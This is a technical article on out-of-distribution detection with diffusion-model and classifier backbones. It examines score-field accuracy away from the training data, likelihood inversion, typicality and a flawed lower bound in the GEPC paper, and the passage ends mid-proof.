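# Out-of-distribution detection when the backbone or its training data change

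## What an out-of-distribution detector is fitted to

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether a single input belongs to the kind of data that a machine-learning system is meant to handle. For example, a food classifier should reject a selfie, and a driving system should hand control to the driver when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training data. Both examples come from *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which dates the name of the task to 2017.

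An input can be "different" only relative to a reference distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors, found that earlier work had mostly left this reference undefined, and proposed a definition of out-of-distribution. Another distribution is out-of-distribution relative to the reference if some region of the data space holds as much of the other distribution's probability as one likes and essentially none of the reference's. The paper's example is a photograph of a car compared with a collection of animal pictures. The definition compares two bodies of data without involving a neural network, and someone has to choose the reference data.

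That choice includes deciding which differences matter. Yang and colleagues separate a change of class from a change of style or domain. Most work on images tries to detect only new classes, so a blurry photo of a dog still counts as in-distribution if dogs are a known class. They add that for medical images it can be reasonable to reject images with either kind of change.

A detector usually relies on a trained network, the backbone, which has its own training data. The standard definition assumes that this data is also what counts as normal for the detector, so "out-of-distribution" means "unlike the training data". When the two differ, there are three distributions. The source distribution, r, is what the backbone learned from. The reference distribution, q, is what counts as normal for the detector. The outlier distribution, p, is what the detector should flag.

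Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, tested a case in which all three differ. They took an image generator trained on photographs of celebrity faces (CelebA), treated small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) as normal, and used their detector, DiffPath, to flag photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The faces served only to train the generator and count as neither normal nor abnormal in this task. The aim was to avoid training a new model for every reference set, as earlier detectors built on generative models required.

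### Detection scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector reduces each input to one number, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. Papers differ on whether a higher score means an input is more or less outlying. Here, higher means more outlying, so the detector flags every input that scores at or above the threshold.

The most common measure of success, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn outlier gets a higher detection score than a randomly drawn reference input, with ties counted as half. Researchers estimate it as the fraction of test pairs that the detector orders correctly (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). DiffPath reaches 0.910 in the running case, so it correctly orders about 91 of every 100 pairs of a house number and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Random scores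 would give 0.5, and a lower value means that the detector tends to rank outliers below reference inputs. Heng and colleagues got 0.091 when they trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, because the model usually gave SVHN's house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's photographs.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) defines FPR95 (false positive rate at 95%) as the fraction of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold lets 95% of reference inputs through. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) formally defines that threshold as the 95th percentile of the reference inputs' detection scores. On the deliberately hard test set of Rozumnyi and colleagues, every combination of classifier and detector accepted at least 51% of the outliers at this threshold.

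Some papers use the same label for the opposite quantity. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and then counts false alarms among clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues also treat outliers as the positive class. The difference matters when a detector moves to new data, because setting a threshold to catch 95% of anomalies requires a sample of them, whereas reference data is enough to set one that accepts 95% of reference inputs.

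Near outliers closely resemble the reference data, while far outliers barely do. With CIFAR-10 as the reference, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 in the near group, since it too shows individual objects, and SVHN in the far group. DiffPath's AUROC with the face-trained model falls from 0.910 on SVHN to 0.590 on CIFAR-100. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to sort this way, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its outlier sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" there means "hard for the detectors tried so far", which depends somewhat on those detectors' backbones. In both groupings, "near" and "far" describe the outliers' distance from q and don't indicate their distance from r.

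### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise, which it learns to do from deliberately corrupted images. The corruption is called the forward process. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes it as gradually turning data into noise, and *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes the end point as an image indistinguishable from pure noise.

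One training step goes as follows. Take a training image x₀, pick a noise level t, draw random Gaussian noise ε of the same size as the image, and mix the two:

x_t = a_t x₀ + σ_t ε, with a_t² + σ_t² = 1.

At low noise levels a_t is close to 1 and the image is nearly intact; at high levels σ_t is close to 1 and the image is almost entirely lost. The network is trained to predict ε from x_t and t, with squared error as the loss. Many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same x_t, so the best prediction is the average of the noise over all of them. To generate a new image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until the image is clean.

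The predicted noise, divided by σ_t and negated, is the model's estimate of the score field, which is the gradient of the log density of the noised training images. At any point in image space, the score gives the direction in which this density increases fastest. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the network as learning a field of local denoising directions, with a separate field for each noise level. Every x₀ in training came from r, so in the running example the model learns the score field of noisy faces. The training objective constrains this field very little at inputs far from those noisy faces.

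### Features and logits in a classifier

The other common backbone is an image classifier. Its second-to-last (penultimate) layer represents the image as a list of numbers, called its features. The final layer multiplies the features by learned weights to give one number per class, called a logit. A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

Detectors use different parts of this chain. The oldest baseline uses the largest softmax probability, on the theory that it is lower for unfamiliar inputs. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features lie from those of the reference data, allowing for how much the reference features vary in each direction. Others combine features with logits. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) also includes detectors that use shallower layers and one that uses gradients. All of these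 detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained network without retraining it.

For a classifier, r and q usually coincide, at least nominally, but the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested show how loose the match can be. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet-1K. Three others were pre-trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Two more, DINOv2 and DINOv3, were pre-trained without labels on huge image collections, and the team then froze them and trained only a final layer on ImageNet-1K. All of these classifiers have the same reference set, but their sources differ. The source can even contain the outliers. SSB-hard, a standard near-outlier set for ImageNet-1K, draws its 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, so a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K may already have learned to classify them.

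### Four pieces that can each be mismatched

It helps to take a detector apart, because each piece answers to different data.

The backbone is trained first and is not adjusted afterwards. In the running example, it is the diffusion model trained on faces, and it depends on r, its architecture and its training method.

The next component is the statistic, the quantity that the detector computes from the backbone. DiffPath carries an image towards pure noise in ten steps, along a path determined by the network's own noise predictions. It computes six numbers per image by summing the first, second and third powers of the predicted noise, and of the rate at which the prediction changes from step to step. Other statistics computed from much the same network give different results. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector of the same name that flips, rotates and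 shifts the noisy image and measures how far the score field fails to transform in the same way. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, again with a face-trained model, it reaches an AUROC of 0.842.

A statistic can also discard information the detector needs. Heng and colleagues tried an earlier version of DiffPath that kept only the overall size of the changes in the prediction. It could not separate CIFAR-10 images from the same images with every pixel value negated (AUROC 0.500), because the two paths mirror each other. The six-number version, which keeps the signs, reached 0.994.

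The detector depends on q through its reference statistics. DiffPath runs the CIFAR-10 training images through the frozen face model, collects the six numbers for each image, and fits a mixture of Gaussians to them. A test image gets a high detection score if its six numbers fall where the fitted density is low. For the Mahalanobis detector, the reference statistics are the means and covariance of the features. Reference statistics are specific to the backbone that produced them, so anyone who changes the backbone has to compute them again. The largest softmax probability has no reference statistics. It depends on the classes the classifier learned, so the reference collection can't be changed separately from the classifier.

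A detector also needs a threshold and settings, such as which noise levels to use, how many neighbours to compare with, and how to resize the input. Researchers choose these in different ways. Where a method required tuning, Krumpl and colleagues used held-out data that included outliers. GEPC uses only reference data and keeps the noise levels at which its statistic varies least, relative to its mean, across reference images.

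Heng and colleagues found that resizing had led their detector to separate blurred images from sharp ones. Their ImageNet-trained model takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, so CIFAR-10 images had to be enlarged, which blurs them, while CelebA images had to be shrunk. With CIFAR-10 as reference and CelebA as outliers, the AUROC was 0.999. When they first shrank the CelebA images to CIFAR-10's size and then enlarged both sets in the same way, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

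Recalibration means refitting the reference statistics or the threshold on reference data while keeping the backbone frozen. It takes little compute. To make SVHN the reference in the running case, one runs the house numbers through the face model and fits a new density. Because recalibration doesn't change the network, the six numbers still come from a model trained on faces.

### Two meanings of "cross-backbone"

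The literature uses "cross-backbone" for two different situations. In the strict sense, which GEPC uses, the backbone is trained on one distribution and detection uses another as its reference, so r and q differ. The running case is an example. In a more extreme example from GEPC, Rouzoumka and colleagues applied a model trained on LSUN, a collection of ordinary photographs, to radar images of the sea. Empty water was the reference, and patches containing ships or their wakes were the outliers.

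The other meaning concerns whether a detection recipe that works with one network architecture or training method also works with another. In this case, r may equal q throughout. In the cleanest example, Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 detectors to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) varies the architecture instead. A rule for choosing among detectors, learned on VGG-13, beat the best fixed choice in 9 of 12 comparisons on ResNet-18. Both are convolutional networks, however, and the rule would probably need refitting for transformers, according to the study.

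One experiment can involve both a change of backbone and a difference between the source (the backbone's training data) and the reference. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-backbone" for comparisons between two families of diffusion model, improved-diffusion and EDM. The two families number their noise levels differently, so the levels must be aligned for a fair comparison. The paper's main test uses models trained on CIFAR-10 and twelve pairings of reference and outliers. CIFAR-10 is the reference in four pairings. In the other eight, the source and the reference also differ, so an average over all twelve mixes pairings where they match with pairings where they don't.

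### The image datasets

The same collections turn up as source, reference and outliers, so a dataset's name does not settle its role.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrity faces |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes of animals and vehicles |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of the same size in a hundred other classes |
| SVHN | House numbers photographed from the street |
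| Textures (DTD) | Close-ups of patterned surfaces |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small greyscale pictures of clothing |
| Places365 | Photographs of scenes |
| LSUN | Photographs of scenes and objects, churches among them |
| ImageNet-1K | About 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-200 | A 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K |
| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced-size ImageNet photographs in 200 classes |
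| ImageNet-21K | The much larger parent collection of ImageNet-1K |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images from ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K |
| NINCO | 5,879 hand-picked images showing no ImageNet-1K class |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 mislabelled ImageNet-1K validation images that show none of its classes |
| iNaturalist | Photographs of plants and animals |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs selected from the Open Images collection |
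| HRSID | High-resolution radar images containing ships |

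## Where a diffusion model's score field is accurate

A detector built on a diffusion model uses the model's estimate of the score field, which is more accurate in some parts of image space than in others. The training loss determines where the estimate should be accurate.

### What the training loss constrains

For a noised source image x_t = a_t x₀ + σ_t ε and a noise-predicting network ε_θ, the training loss at noise level t is

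L(t) = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖², with x₀ drawn from r and ε from N(0, I).

The best prediction, the average noise E[ε | x_t], gives the score field for the following reason. Let r_t be the density of noised source images. It is a blend of Gaussian bumps, one centred on a_t x₀ for each source image x₀, all with variance σ_t². For a single bump, the gradient of the log density at x is −(x − a_t x₀)/σ_t², which equals −ε/σ_t. Differentiating the whole blend averages this over all the images that could have produced x, so

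∇ log r_t(x) = −E[ε | x_t = x] / σ_t.

The same identity gives the best estimate of the clean image, (x + σ_t² ∇ log r_t(x)) / a_t, known as Tweedie's formula. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) derives it as the basis for a detector that uses denoising errors.

Writing s_θ for the learned score field, −ε_θ/σ_t, turns the loss into

L(t) = σ_t² E ‖s_θ(x, t) − ∇ log r_t(x)‖² + constant, with x drawn from r_t.

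The constant is the part of the noise that no network could predict. Training a network this way is called denoising score matching. The loss is averaged only over noised source images, so an error at a point x counts in proportion to r_t(x). A model trained on faces could therefore be badly wrong on lightly noised images of house numbers with almost no effect on its training loss.

### Low-density regions

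Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, demonstrated the problem in two dimensions. A fifth of their data came from a Gaussian centred on (−5, −5) and the rest from one centred on (5, 5), both with unit variance. They trained a network on this data without adding noise, using a related method called sliced score matching, and compared its output with the true field. The two agreed only close to the centres, because there were hardly any training points elsewhere.

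The remedy was to add noise at several levels and train one network for all of them. Strong noise spreads the data into the empty regions. Diffusion models now work this way, so the 2019 experiment, which shows the problem without the added noise, gives little evidence of how large a current image model's errors are.

This only partly solves the problem for unfamiliar images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and a standard Gaussian vector with that many entries nearly always has a length between 53 and 58. The noised copies of one training image therefore lie in a thin shell of radius about 55σ_t. In *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) call the union of these shells the supervision region. For ImageNet, they found practically no overlap between shells until about 80% of the way from clean image to pure noise.

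They then compared the score fields learned by image generators of four sizes with the exact score field of the finite training set. Larger models matched the exact field better inside the shells and worse outside them. When they added noise to a training image, up to a level within that first 80%, and denoised it with the largest model, they recovered the original image.

The shells mark where the loss determines the network's output. Outside them, the output depends on the architecture and the training recipe, and it can still be useful. Ordinary image generation leaves the shells after a few steps and still produces good pictures, whereas a model that matched the training set's exact field everywhere could only reproduce its training images. A new face also falls outside the shells at low noise, because its distance from the nearest training face adds to the length of the noise.

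REPA adds a loss term that aligns a diffusion model's internal features with those of another pretrained network. Song and colleagues found that it changed the learned field a lot outside the shells but barely inside them. Two backbones with the same source data and similar losses can therefore differ most outside the shells, on the kind of input a cross-backbone detector uses them for.

### Theory near a data manifold

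Most theory assumes that clean images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) describes the exact score field around such a surface at low noise. The field is a pull towards the nearest point on the surface, with strength equal to the distance divided by the noise variance, plus terms that stay bounded as the noise shrinks. At distance 1 and variance 0.01, the pull has strength 100. The bounded terms encode which parts of the surface are more densely populated.

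At low noise, the score field mainly encodes where the data are and only weakly encodes how probable they are. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) treats these as separate learning problems and shows that they are learned at different rates. *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (2026) proves that generated samples can land exactly on the data manifold even when the learned field has a large relative error, although their distribution along the manifold may be wrong. Sharp, convincing faces are therefore weak evidence that a face model's score field is accurate, even for faces.

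There are positive results too. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) derives how fast the estimated field improves with more data and shows how the manifold's curvature affects that rate. *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (2026) studies data spread over several flat subspaces. It measures error as an average weighted by the density of the noised source data, as the training loss does.

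A guarantee of that kind also applies to reference images, but with a looser bound. The average error over noised reference images equals the average, over noised source images, of the error multiplied by q_t/r_t, where q_t is the density of noised reference data. If q_t is never more than twice r_t, the average error at most doubles. If the reference images lie where r_t is nearly zero, the ratio is so large that the bound is useless.

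### Two different errors

Suppose someone wants the reference's score field but has a network trained on the source. The total error has two parts:

s_θ − ∇ log q_t = (s_θ − ∇ log r_t) + (∇ log r_t − ∇ log q_t).

The first bracket is the network's error in modeling its own source, which better training can reduce. The second is the gap between the source and the reference. This gap depends only on the two datasets and the noise level, so it remains even if the network is perfect. Rouzoumka and colleagues use the left-hand side, which combines both brackets, as the error term in their analysis of GEPC.

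Liang, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Theory on Score-Mismatched Diffusion Models and Zero-Shot Conditional Samplers*, study what happens when someone samples from a target distribution using a network trained on a different one. They separate the effect of this mismatch from the network's own error. The mismatch biases the samples in proportion to the gap between the two distributions, accumulated over all the steps. They have to assume that the network's own error is small on average over noised *target* data, which they consider very likely when the two distributions are close. When the distributions are far apart, the training loss gives no reason to expect this error to be small.

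#### The Gaussian case

The second error is easy to calculate when both distributions are Gaussian. Let the source be N(0, I) and the reference N(a, I), where a is a fixed vector, and write ᾱ for a_t², as is usual. Noising shrinks the reference mean to √ᾱ a. The variance stays at ᾱ + (1 − ᾱ) = 1 for both. The two exact score fields are

∇ log r_t(x) = −x and ∇ log q_t(x) = −(x − √ᾱ a),

so they differ by √ᾱ |a| at every point. No amount of training on the source would change that. For |a| = 10:

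| ᾱ | Gap in the score field | Gap in the predicted noise | Gap in the denoised image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 (light noise) | 9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 7.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.01 (heavy noise) | 1 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

The last two columns convert the same gap into other units. The predicted noise is the score field times −σ_t, and Tweedie's formula gives the denoised image. As the noise grows, the gap shrinks in the score field but grows in the denoised image. This is because a heavily noised input carries little information, so the denoiser returns roughly the source's mean, which is ten units from the reference's. Heavy noise can therefore make a backbone more or less interchangeable, depending on which quantity the detector computes.

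The example is also relevant to the network's own error, because with light noise the network has had essentially no training data where the reference lies. At ᾱ = 0.81, the centre of the noised reference is nine standard deviations from the centre of the noised source, and q_t/r_t at the reference's centre is about 4 × 10¹⁷. At ᾱ = 0.01, the ratio is about 1.6.

A network could in principle learn the simple rule −x and apply it everywhere, which would remove the first error at any distance. But when Song and colleagues trained a network on Gaussian data, it still followed the individual training points inside the shells rather than the simple rule.

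#### Measuring the gap on images

For real images nobody knows the exact fields, but the gap is related to a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Shoushtari, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models*, use the identity

KL(r ‖ q) = ∫ E ‖∇ log r_σ(x) − ∇ log q_σ(x)‖² σ dσ,

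where r_σ and q_σ are the two distributions after adding noise of standard deviation σ to the unscaled images, x is drawn from r_σ, and the integral runs over all noise levels. They trained one diffusion model on photographs of faces and others on painted and sculpted faces, animal faces and microscope images. The artworks came out closest to the photographs, as one would hope.

The estimate assumes that both networks are accurate, but it applies the animal model, for example, to noised photographs of people, which that model never trained on. The measured divergence therefore includes any errors the model makes on those images. The ordering of the datasets is plausible, but the numbers don't isolate the second error.

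### Denoisers on unfamiliar images

There is good reason to expect denoisers to transfer best to unfamiliar images when the noise is light, even though light noise looks like the worst case so far. *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025), a paper on training with imperfect data, points out that removing a little noise requires only a small patch of the image around each pixel, and small patches from different image collections look much alike. A house number looks nothing like a face, but its edges and smooth areas have close counterparts in face photographs. The paper therefore trains denoisers on out-of-distribution images only at low noise levels.

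In the density argument, each image is a single point in a space of thousands of dimensions, but a network that works on patches can reuse what it learned from other images. Its output on house numbers can therefore be sensible even though, as the density argument correctly holds, the loss doesn't constrain it there.

Image restoration gives some practical evidence. Here, an algorithm combines a blurred or incomplete measurement with a diffusion model of what images look like. *FB-GDM* (2026) used a model trained on faces to restore 30 blurred ImageNet pictures. The main structures survived and no face-like features appeared. By contrast, Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, compared several diffusion-based methods with simpler ones, mainly on computed tomography, and concluded that diffusion models are sensitive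 to a change of data and can produce deceptive structures.

The two findings are easier to reconcile given how much the measurement constrains the answer. Denker and colleagues count removing a known blur among the problems where the measurement largely determines the answer. *FB-GDM* argues that its blur removes most of the fine detail and so gives the face model more influence. Even so, restoring thirty pictures from blurred originals is a fairly easy test. It shows that a face model doesn't have to turn every image into a face, but not that its score field is accurate on every image.

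If a diffusion model restores unfamiliar images well, that is in one sense evidence that its score field is inaccurate. At low noise, the exact score field of faces would pull a noisy house number towards the nearest face, so a face model that removes the noise and leaves the digits intact departs from that field. In the terms used above, the network's error partly cancels the gap between source and reference. A small total error may therefore come from two large ones, and a claim that a model is "accurate on unfamiliar images" is ambiguous unless it specifies which distribution's score field is meant.

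### Images carried to Gaussian noise

This ambiguity matters for an observation that motivated DiffPath's use of a single network. Heng and colleagues ran images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA along DiffPath's path towards pure noise, once with a model trained on ImageNet and once with one trained on CelebA. The team was surprised that both models turned the images into something close to standard Gaussian noise, even kinds of images they had not been trained on.

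If a network has learned the exact score field of a dataset, images from that dataset must end up as standard Gaussian noise. An image that ends up looking like noise may still come from a different dataset. But the path from image to noise is deterministic and reversible, so two different distributions can't end up as exactly the same noise. With the exact score field of faces, for example, only faces would end up exactly Gaussian.

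The difference is hard to spot in the Gaussian example. When the source is N(0, I), the noising process shrinks each sample towards zero and the exact score field cancels that shrinkage, so samples don't move. Samples from N(a, I) therefore end where they started, and their mean is still ten units off. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, that is a shift of 0.18 standard deviations per number. This is too small to notice in a picture, although the two score fields differ by 9 at ᾱ = 0.81.

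Heng and colleagues acknowledge that some end points still contain features of the original image, for instance with the face model. They argue that the predictions remain accurate enough for detecting outliers, and they rest that claim on their detection results. This is a reasonable standard, but a different one from accuracy. The pictures rule out a network whose predictions go haywire on new data. They can't show whether it follows the source's field, the new data's field or something in between. A detector can work in any of these cases, provided that reference images and outliers give different outputs. (Using distance from the source manifold to predict that difference is a separate argument, which needs its own assumptions.)

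### Why a high likelihood is not enough

Training the diffusion model on the reference data itself makes the second error zero and should make the first small on reference images. The obvious detection score would be the negative log-likelihood, which is high for images to which the model assigns low probability.

But this detection score gave the inverted AUROC of 0.091 with CIFAR-10 as the reference and SVHN as the outliers. Heng and colleagues report 0.990 for the same method when the datasets are swapped. A detector that recognised unfamiliar images should do reasonably well in both directions. This one mostly ranks SVHN's house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images, whichever dataset the model was trained on.

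The size of the failure varies between implementations. Javid and colleagues report 0.545 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which is close to chance and far from 0.091. Neither result would be useful in practice. Rouzoumka and colleagues list 0.091 under a face-trained backbone, but all nine likelihood results in their table are identical to those of Heng and colleagues, who used models trained on the reference data. The 0.091 is therefore not evidence about the effect of changing the backbone.

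#### Easy images

In practice, a diffusion model computes a bound on an image's likelihood. The bound is essentially a weighted sum of denoising errors over the noise levels, so images that are easy to denoise get a high likelihood.

Javid and colleagues worked out what this does to detection for the plain denoising error. Take an ideal denoiser for the source. Its average error on outliers minus its average error on source images is the sum of two terms:

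- the difference in difficulty, meaning the error that an ideal denoiser *for the outliers* would make on them, minus the error that the source's ideal denoiser makes on source images;
- (σ_t⁴/a_t²) E ‖∇ log r_t − ∇ log p_t‖², averaged over noised outliers, with p_t as their density.

The second term is never negative and helps detection by raising the error on outliers. The first term is negative when the outliers are simpler images. If it is also larger in magnitude than the second, outliers have a lower average error than source images.

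To check this on real images, they also trained a denoiser on SVHN. SVHN's house numbers were indeed easier to denoise. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the source, the mismatch term offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. The estimated terms summed to within 8.3% of the observed difference, which is good agreement given that the estimates used trained networks in place of ideal ones.

An inversion can occur even when the outliers aren't simpler than the source data. In another example from the same paper, the source data lie on two parallel sheets and the outliers lie halfway between them. Heavy noise makes it impossible to determine which sheet a point came from, so the denoiser predicts the middle. This prediction is right for the outliers but wrong for all the source data. The correct order returns with less noise.

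#### Typicality

Even a perfect density model can assign its highest density to a point far from almost all samples. The standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at zero, but almost all its samples lie about 55 units away, because there is far more volume at that distance. The region where almost all samples fall is called the typical set.

Now suppose the reference is N(0, I) and the outliers come from N(0, 0.81 I), so each coordinate's standard deviation is 10% smaller. The outliers' log-likelihood under the exact reference density is on average 292 higher than that of reference samples, whose log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of only 39. A detector that flags low likelihood would rank practically every outlier as more normal than the reference data, even with no network and no error in the density.

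A typicality test avoids this by flagging likelihoods that are unusually high or low, which requires reference data to establish what is usual. Heng and colleagues include results for such a test with Glow, an older type of generative model. Its AUROC was 0.870 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.548 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, because a two-sided test can't separate two sets of images with very similar likelihoods.

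## The argument from distance to the source manifold

Detectors based on likelihood or typicality measure how probable an image is, whereas GEPC measures whether the network treats an image and, for example, its mirror image alike. Rouzoumka and colleagues give a mathematical argument for using GEPC with a backbone trained on other data. In their argument, the inconsistency between the two treatments grows with an image's distance from the source manifold, so outliers far from the source should stand out. Proposition 4.3 of the paper supports this with an upper and a lower bound on the inconsistency. The upper bound is correct, but the lower bound, which is needed to show that outliers stand out, is false as printed, and the obvious repair makes it vacuous.

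### The GEPC residual

Take a noised image x and write s for the network's score field at that noise level. Let T be a transformation that only moves pixels around, such as a left-right flip. GEPC transforms the image, computes the score field there, transforms that field back, and compares the result with the score field of the original image. The squared length of the difference is the residual:

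R(x, T) = ‖T⁻¹ s(Tx) − s(x)‖².

The score field has one number for every pixel and colour, so it can be flipped like an image. If the residual is zero at every input, the field is *equivariant* under T.

For 32 by 32 pixel images, GEPC uses seven transformations: leaving the image unchanged, two flips, rotations by 90 and 180 degrees, and one-pixel shifts in two directions, with pixels that leave one edge wrapping around to the opposite edge. It averages over all seven and then over a few noise levels. With the default two noise levels, this takes 16 network evaluations per image.

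Rouzoumka and colleagues prove that a density's exact score field is equivariant under T if and only if every image is as probable as its transformed copy. They illustrate the residual using a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v in each direction, and take negation (x becomes −x) as the transformation. The exact score field is −(x − μ)/v, and the residual is 4‖μ‖²/v². The residual therefore grows as μ moves away from zero, whereas the average squared length of the score field doesn't depend on μ.

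But this example doesn't by itself connect the residual with distance, because the residual is the same at every x. The example compares distributions, each with its own score field, whereas a detector compares inputs using a single fixed network. If that network had learned the field −(x − μ)/v, an input at μ and an input a thousand units away would get the same residual.

### The four premises

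The cross-backbone argument makes four assumptions about the network, all at one noise level.

**A projection that commutes with the transformations.** A map π sends each input x to a point on a surface M, the source manifold. The distance from x to the manifold is d(x) = ‖x − π(x)‖. The map must satisfy π(Tx) = Tπ(x) for every transformation T in use. For example, flipping an image and then projecting it must give the same result as projecting it and then flipping.

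The score field s has Lipschitz constant L in the region considered, meaning that between any two inputs x and y in that region, it changes by at most L times their distance: ‖s(x) − s(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

**Growth away from the manifold.** Between π(x) and x, the score field changes by at least m·d(x) in the direction pointing back to the manifold. This has to hold only for inputs beyond some minimum distance from the manifold.

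**A small residual on the manifold.** The network is nearly equivariant at points of M.

The projection is a reasonable idealisation near a smooth surface. It's well defined within a distance called the reach, where every point has a single nearest point on the surface. A circle's reach is its radius, since every point on the circle is equally near the centre. The idealisation also assumes light noise, when, according to *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data*, projection onto the manifold itself describes the score field. With heavy noise, an input could have come from many distant parts of the surface, and flat approximations to the surface describe the field better.

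Commuting with the transformations requires M to contain the transformed copy of each of its points. With GEPC's seven transformations, the source manifold of a face model would have to include upside-down and sideways faces, but the faces in the training photographs are almost all upright. *EquiReg* (Tolooshams, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar residual to keep restored images close to realistic ones, and it avoids this problem by using only left-right mirroring for faces, which keeps them upright. For ImageNet, it uses rotations.

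The growth premise has good theoretical support close to the manifold. At low noise, the exact field pulls x towards the nearest point with strength d(x)/σ_t², which gives m ≈ 1/σ_t². *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) reaches a matching result for the denoised image, which barely changes when the input moves perpendicular to the manifold. This is because the clean images that could have produced a noised input differ mostly in directions along the manifold. The result holds only when the noise is small and the input is within a tube around the manifold that is narrower than the reach. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* likewise proves its formula only within half the reach. A radar image or a house number may be far outside such a tube around the face manifold.

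GEPC's appendix also extends the argument from the exact field to the trained network by assuming that the network's error stays below a fixed bound at *every* point of the tube. A low training loss can't guarantee this because the loss is an average.

### The upper bound

Write z = π(x). The transformations preserve lengths, and the projection of Tx is Tz, so Tx is exactly as far from the manifold as x is. Adding and subtracting the score field at z and Tz gives

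T⁻¹s(Tx) − s(x) = [T⁻¹s(Tz) − s(z)] + T⁻¹[s(Tx) − s(Tz)] − [s(x) − s(z)].

The first bracket is the inconsistency at the projected point. Each of the other two has length at most L·d(x), by the Lipschitz premise. The triangle inequality then bounds the length of the whole by that of the first bracket plus 2L·d(x). Squaring this, and using (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², gives

R(x, T) ≤ 2R(z, T) + 8L² d(x)².

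Averaging over the transformations gives the upper bound in the proposition. The bound means that an input near the manifold can't have a large residual if the network is nearly equivariant there. The derivation is sound and doesn't use the growth premise.

How close an image must be to the source manifold depends on L, which may be very large. *Wasserstein Convergence of ODE-Based Samplers in Decentralized Diffusion Model* (2026) proves that for data within distance B of the origin, the exact score field has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ_t² + a_t²B²/σ_t⁴. For images of CIFAR-10's size with pixel values between −1 and 1, B is at most about 55. At the light noise level used earlier (a_t² = 0.81), the formula gives about 69,000, of which the first term contributes 5.3. The second term matters midway between two very different source images, where a small change in the input changes which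 of them the denoiser returns.

That is a worst case, and smooth source distributions behave much better. But *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the exact field of a finite training set can come close to it. When the training images are well separated, the field's Lipschitz constant grows at least like 1/σ_t⁴ as the noise shrinks. So a backbone that has memorised its training images may have a far weaker upper bound than one that has generalised.

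### Why the lower bound fails

To flag outliers, one needs to know that their residual is large, which an upper bound can't show. The lower bound printed in the paper is

average of R(x, T) over T ≥ ((m − L) d(x) − ρ(x))²,

where ρ(x) is the square root of the average residual at π(x). If ρ is negligible, the right-hand side becomes (m − L)² d(x)², and doubling the distance quadruples the guaranteed residual.

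The problem is that m can't exceed L. Between π(x) and x, the score field changes by at most L·d(x) in total, and by at least m·d(x) in one direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change in one direction can't be larger than the total change, so m ≤ L and (m − L) d(x) − ρ(x) is never positive.

The proof, in the paper's Appendix B.3, starts correctly. The triangle inequality gives

‖T⁻¹s(Tx) − s(x)‖ ≥ (m − L) d(x) − ‖T⁻¹s(Tz) − s(z)‖.

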